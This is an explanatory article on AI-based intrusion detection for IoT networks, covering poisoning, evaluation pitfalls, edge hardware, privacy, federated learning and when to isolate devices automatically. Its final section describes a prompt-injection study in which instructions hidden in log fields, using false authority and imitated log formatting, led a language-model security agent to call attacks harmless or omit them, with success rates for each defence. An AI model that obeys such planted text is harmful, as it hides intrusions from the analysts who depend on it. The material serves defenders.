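A company that learns from 10,000 cameras relies on data from places it can't guard. An attacker who hijacks ten of the cameras can feed false records into the shared dataset. Someone could also scan decoys to create a false surge or hide a real one.

People can inspect only a small share of a large dataset. Suppose an attacker has inserted 250 false records and an analyst checks 1,000 records at random. The analyst has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one false record if the dataset contains 100,000 records, but only about a 2.5% chance if it contains 10 million. Automatic filters can check every record but may miss clean-label poisoning.

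The collected data can also help attackers choose targets. Azizi and colleagues distinguished their 21 device types using only 22 statistics about each connection, such as packet sizes and timing, so encryption didn't hide which device was communicating. Someone who stole an internet provider's traffic records could use the same method to find homes with a camera that has a known flaw. A factory's records could reveal which controllers it uses and when its production lines are idle.

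### Checking a claim of 99% accuracy

The results that Neto and colleagues published with CICIoT2023 show how to read such a claim. All five of their methods were more than 98% accurate at separating attacks from normal traffic. A reader can ask several questions about this:

- How well would guessing do? Since 97.6% of the dataset's records are attacks, calling everything an attack would be 97.6% accurate.
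- How does the model do on each class? The perceptron, a very simple model, had an F1 score of only 81% because it often misclassified normal traffic. In a harder test with eight classes, models often mistook web attacks for normal traffic or for other attacks.
- How did the researchers split the data? They shuffled all the records before setting 20% aside for testing, so near-copies could end up on both sides.
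- Which clues did the model receive? The researchers removed the time stamps but kept the different averaging windows for floods and normal traffic.
- Does a simple method do about as well? Here even the perceptron passed 98%, which suggests that the task was easy or that accuracy was the wrong measure.
- Did the test include another network, a later period or new types of attack? This one didn't.
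- How many false alarms would there be each day? A reader needs the false-positive rate and the amount of normal traffic to work this out, and accuracy gives neither.

Repeated runs also matter, because a four-point difference means little if scores vary by eight points between runs. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) also calls for measuring speed, memory use and how much legitimate traffic still gets through when a detector is meant for installation.

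A very high overall score can reflect real success on some attacks and hide complete failure on others. Roy and Minu's three nonlinear models detected over 99.8% of floods in recordings kept out of training, using only the behavior of the traffic. With the same features, they detected none of the flows in which a device secretly signaled its operator through apparently ordinary address lookups. The dataset had only 1,611 of these flows and more than a million normal ones, so missing all of them barely affected the overall score.

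## Choosing where defensive AI runs and what it may do unasked

A detector can run on the device it protects, on the local gateway that connects a building's devices to the internet, or on a cloud company's servers. The choice affects what resources the detector has, how quickly it reacts and who learns about the people in the building. The owner also has to decide which alarms software may act on without asking, since acting on a false alarm could shut down a working device.

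### What small hardware can manage

Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering IoT Security*, put detectors on an ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi chip common in smart plugs and bulbs. A neural network took up 26 kilobytes and had an F1 score of 96%. A decision tree scored 99% but was about ten times larger. Both scores come from 24 hours of traffic from a single device, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on other networks.

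Energy was a bigger problem than memory. The device normally drew 0.355 watts, but 0.930 watts while running the model. A battery that lasts a day in normal use would last about nine hours if the model ran constantly. The researchers therefore first ran simple checks that caught malformed packets without the model, but these checks still raised the power draw to 0.630 watts. An attacker could drain the battery by sending traffic that keeps the model busy.

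During a flood, the model also took so much processor time that the device stopped sending its readings. The researchers solved this by moving the model to the chip's second core, which most chips of this kind don't have.

Speed is rarely an obstacle. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a first-stage detector for radio jamming that takes 9 to 17 milliseconds on a similar chip and needs less than 17 kilobytes of working memory. The table adds measurements from *Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Encrypted Traffic Classification on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025), *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) and *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026):

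| Hardware | Task | Time per decision | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Classify encrypted traffic | 115 ms | 28.9 mJ |
| Cortex-M7 microcontroller | Classify encrypted traffic | 31 ms | 7.9 mJ |
| Raspberry Pi 3B+ | Detect attacks on industrial devices | 27 ms | 6.75 mJ |
| Siemens industrial gateway | Detect floods | 2.9 ms | 3.5 mJ |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Detect floods | 0.6 ms | 1.3 mJ |

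The Raspberry Pi 3B+ ran a gradient boosting model that needed 75 kilobytes of storage and was 95.25% accurate. A neural network was 96.73% accurate but took 300 milliseconds. The energy figures in the first three rows all imply a power of exactly 0.25 watts, so they were probably calculated by assuming constant power. The Raspberry Pi 5 drew about 2.2 watts more than when idle.

The detector on the Siemens gateway needed 31 megabytes of memory. At the 340 flows a second the gateway handled in live tests, the model would add about 1.2 watts to the gateway's power use, which matters little for equipment that plugs into the wall.

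### Device, gateway or cloud

*Observability, Not Placement* (Aljumaily, Abd and Alseelawi, 2026) compared running defensive AI on devices, at the gateway and in the cloud, using a simulated city district with 200 traffic counters, light sensors and energy meters. The gateway and the cloud used the same kind of model, while the devices had a much smaller one. A fourth system made decisions at the gateway but also used longer-term history from the cloud.

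| Location | F1 score | Median time to first alarm | Detection traffic sent to the cloud | False alarms an hour without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.45 | 9 s | 6 bytes/s | 0 |
| Gateway | 0.54 | 11 s | 10 bytes/s | 54 |
| Cloud | 0.54 | 33 s | 8,605 bytes/s | 9 |
| Gateway with cloud history | 0.55 | 12 s | 411 bytes/s | 6 |

The cloud was slow mainly because it processed readings in 30-second batches. With continuous processing, its median delay fell to 12 seconds. The cloud also lost some accuracy when the connection was poor, while the gateway did not.

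Every system caught the floods, but the device's own detector caught no falsified readings, because it couldn't compare them with those of neighboring sensors. Even the gateway caught only 32% of false data injection and 15% of replays, in which a hijacked device resends its own old readings. Moving the detector doesn't solve this. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that the lighting controller vary each lamp's brightness slightly in a secret pattern, so that old readings replayed by a light sensor would not match the current pattern. They haven't tested this or calibrated the simulation to a real city.

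Cloud detection also requires moving and storing more data. If 1,000 devices each send ten 200-byte summaries a minute, the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 200 \times 1{,}440 = 2.88 \text{ billion bytes a day}$$

or about 2.9 gigabytes. An ordinary office connection can easily carry this, since it averages only 33 kilobytes a second. A company with a million such devices would have to receive and protect 2.9 terabytes a day.

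The more devices a detector covers, the more damage an attacker can do by breaking into the system that runs it. An attacker who takes over a camera may be able to switch off its detector. One who controls the gateway could hide attacks on every device in the building. A cloud service holds records from thousands of buildings, and if it can disconnect devices, an intruder in the service might be able to disconnect them too.

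Splitting a model between the gateway and the cloud can reduce how much sensitive data reaches the cloud. *Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities Across the Contract and Device Layers of Blockchain-Enabled IoT* (2026) runs a 20.5-kilobyte first stage on the gateway. The contents of requests, which may include passwords, stay on the gateway, and processing time rises from 31.2 to 31.7 milliseconds.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about a household

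The packet sizes and timing that detectors use also reveal a lot about the people at home. In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) monitored an apartment for three weeks with the residents' consent. They used three Raspberry Pis and simple scripts, discarded the encrypted contents and kept only per-second totals.

They found all ten of the household's devices and identified some by exact model, partly from names the devices broadcast. From the phone, laptop and television traffic, they worked out when the resident slept, worked from home and went out. They also noticed two guests staying overnight. The Raspberry Pis were in the living room, so the signals only had to cross the apartment's inner walls, and a neighbor might get a weaker signal.

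A virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic through one encrypted tunnel, doesn't necessarily prevent this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a method that infers habits even from VPN traffic. Padding adds dummy data to hide the patterns, but it uses more bandwidth. If the devices do the padding themselves, a detector on the gateway loses the same clues as the eavesdropper.

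A company that runs a cloud detector receives much the same information as these eavesdroppers, but from all its customers.

### Sharing less data

Sending summaries instead of every reading may not reduce accuracy. In the city simulation, the gateway with cloud history sent 20 bytes per device every ten seconds and detected as much as the cloud did when it received every reading. But a summary every few seconds can still show when someone switches on the television. Hourly totals would hide that, but they would also hide many short attacks and still reveal a two-week vacation.

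Federated learning keeps records local and shares only model updates. In *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*, Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a small network of Raspberry Pis. The federated version detected attacks about as well as central training and sent 378 kilobytes in five hours instead of 4.5 megabytes. The saving requires a small model. An update for 3,000 parameters takes about 12 kilobytes, while one for a billion parameters would take 4 gigabytes.

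Updates can still reveal the data behind them. Suppose a very simple detector calculates $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$ and trains on one record $x$ with the loss $L = \frac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$. The gradients it shares are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (\hat{y} - y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \hat{y} - y$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the private record. If the gradients are 0.4 for the packet count, 60 for the byte count and 0.1 for $b$, the record contained 4 packets and 600 bytes.

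Recovering records from an update is harder when the neural network is larger or the update averages many records. In those cases, attackers search for artificial data that would produce the same update, as *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that rebuilding images this way is improbable with modern models and ordinary training. It didn't cover traffic records, which contain far fewer numbers than an image and might be easier to recover. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists other attacks that only determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

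Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one household. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Ignoring $\delta$, including the household can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$, and at most 20 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 3$.

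To hide each contribution to an update, the training program caps its size and then adds noise in proportion to the cap. Many systems cap each record's contribution, which hides a single record but not a household that contributes thousands. To hide the household, the program has to cap the household's whole update.

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, measured how much privacy noise weakens detection, using record-level caps and ten simulated participants. The F1 score was 0.954 without noise and 0.738 with $\varepsilon = 1$. Detection fell most for rare attacks because the model had few records of them to learn from. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the model detected 52.5% of one rare type and only one of the five records of another. The F1 score was 0.007 at first because the researchers hadn't lowered the learning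 rate to suit the noise. A badly tuned test can therefore greatly overstate how much privacy protection weakens detection.

*Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) points out that privacy loss also adds up over training rounds. By the simplest calculation, 30 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each lose as much privacy as one round with $\varepsilon = 3$. Noise also can't hide the alarms themselves, since someone has to know which home has the hijacked camera.

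### When to disconnect a device automatically

Suppose a device is under attack with probability $p$. An attack left alone costs $L$, and a wrongful shutdown costs $C$. Leaving the device connected costs $pL$ on average, and isolating it costs $(1-p)C$, so isolation is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L + C}$$

With $L$ at \$50,000 and $C$ at \$5,000, the threshold is about 9%. For a critical pump with $C$ at \$500,000, it is about 91%.

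*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* calculates what share of a detector's alarms would be real if 0.1% of flows were malicious. With a loose alarm setting, 14% would be real on one dataset and 9% on another. With a strict setting, the shares rise to 79% and 44%. If these shares applied to whole devices, even the loose setting could justify isolating the ordinary device, though only barely on the second dataset, but neither setting could justify stopping the pump.

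If only 0.01% of flows were malicious, the shares on the first dataset would fall to about 2% and 28%, and the loose setting would no longer justify isolating anything.

The formula also leaves out the cost of isolation when the attack is real, even though stopping a pump leaves people without water either way. If isolation always costs $C$, it is worthwhile only when $p > C/L$. For the pump, that threshold would be 1,000%, which no probability can reach, so the operator should never isolate it automatically.

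A milder response can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of attack. If blocking a camera's connections to unfamiliar servers would stop the attack and costs \$100 when the alarm is false, the threshold is 0.2%. Software could block remote logins to the pump while the local controller keeps it running.

### Shutdowns that an attacker provokes

Automatic isolation gives an attacker a new way to shut down a device without breaking into it. The attacker only has to make the device look infected, for example by sending suspicious traffic under its address on a network that doesn't verify senders.

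In the city simulation, attacks unintentionally made harmless devices look suspicious. The gateway's false alarms rose from 54 an hour without attacks to about 301 during them. Most were about devices near an attack, such as those whose packets an overloaded gateway had dropped. An attacker who hijacked a cheap sensor and flooded the gateway might therefore get other, more important devices disconnected.

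Defenders can make this harder by verifying where traffic comes from and requiring a second, independent sign of infection. They can also limit how many devices the software may isolate at once and have each isolation expire unless someone renews it. These precautions give a real attacker more time, so they make the most sense for devices with a high $C$.

### Security agents and the logs they read

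Security teams increasingly use agents built on language models to investigate alarms. These agents can gather records from several systems, explain in plain language what probably happened and propose a response, which saves analysts a lot of reading. Nageshwaran and Ezekiel note that an agent can carry a mistake from one step into the next. They found no benchmark that tests multi-step tool use, speed and resistance to attack together.

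Attackers write part of what these agents read. A server records the username in a failed login and the address in a web request, and an attacker can choose both. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, hid instructions in such fields of artificial logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack harmless. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log system's own formatting worked much better:

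| Defense | Attack labeled harmless (false authority) | Attack omitted or played down in summary (imitated formatting) | No action recommended (imitated formatting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 37% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Fields marked, fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 10% |

No defense was best in every column. Without defenses, the misleading summaries almost always left out the attack or softened it rather than calling it harmless outright, so a program that searched for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of them.

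GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones probably resist such attacks better, though the public contest described earlier suggests that some would still succeed. Pandey and Bhujang tested only attempts to hide an attack. Someone could also try to make a healthy device look compromised, which would be more dangerous if the agent could disconnect it.

### Acting at once or asking a person

The main argument for automatic action is speed. A gateway can raise an alarm within seconds, but a person may need ten minutes to check it, or eight hours if nobody is on duty at night. Suppose an attack costs \$1,000 a minute, an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, and the person always decides correctly.

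| Device | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of waiting 10 minutes | Average cost of waiting 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary device ($C$ = \$5,000) | \$2,500 | \$5,000 | \$240,000 |
| Critical pump ($C$ = \$500,000) | \$250,000 | \$5,000 | \$240,000 |

Software should therefore disconnect the ordinary device immediately. For the pump, asking a person first is much better than acting at once during the day, but only slightly better at night. An operator with such a pump might do better to pay for a night shift than to improve the detector.

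People can't review everything, however. Even with the strict setting, the flood detector would produce 313 false alarms an hour on the first dataset. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than ten hours of work every hour, so asking a person works only if the system does it rarely.

An agent can safely search logs, collect evidence and write a draft report unasked. It can also apply mild, temporary limits to cheap devices. A person should approve anything that stops important equipment, installs firmware, deletes records or gives the agent more access. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial systems. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the guidance also calls for human oversight.

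Closing an alarm needs similar care, because an attacker who plants text in a log usually wants the alarm closed. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that an agent cite the log fields behind any judgment that an event is harmless. The reviewer should check those fields in the original log, since the agent's summary may leave out the attack.
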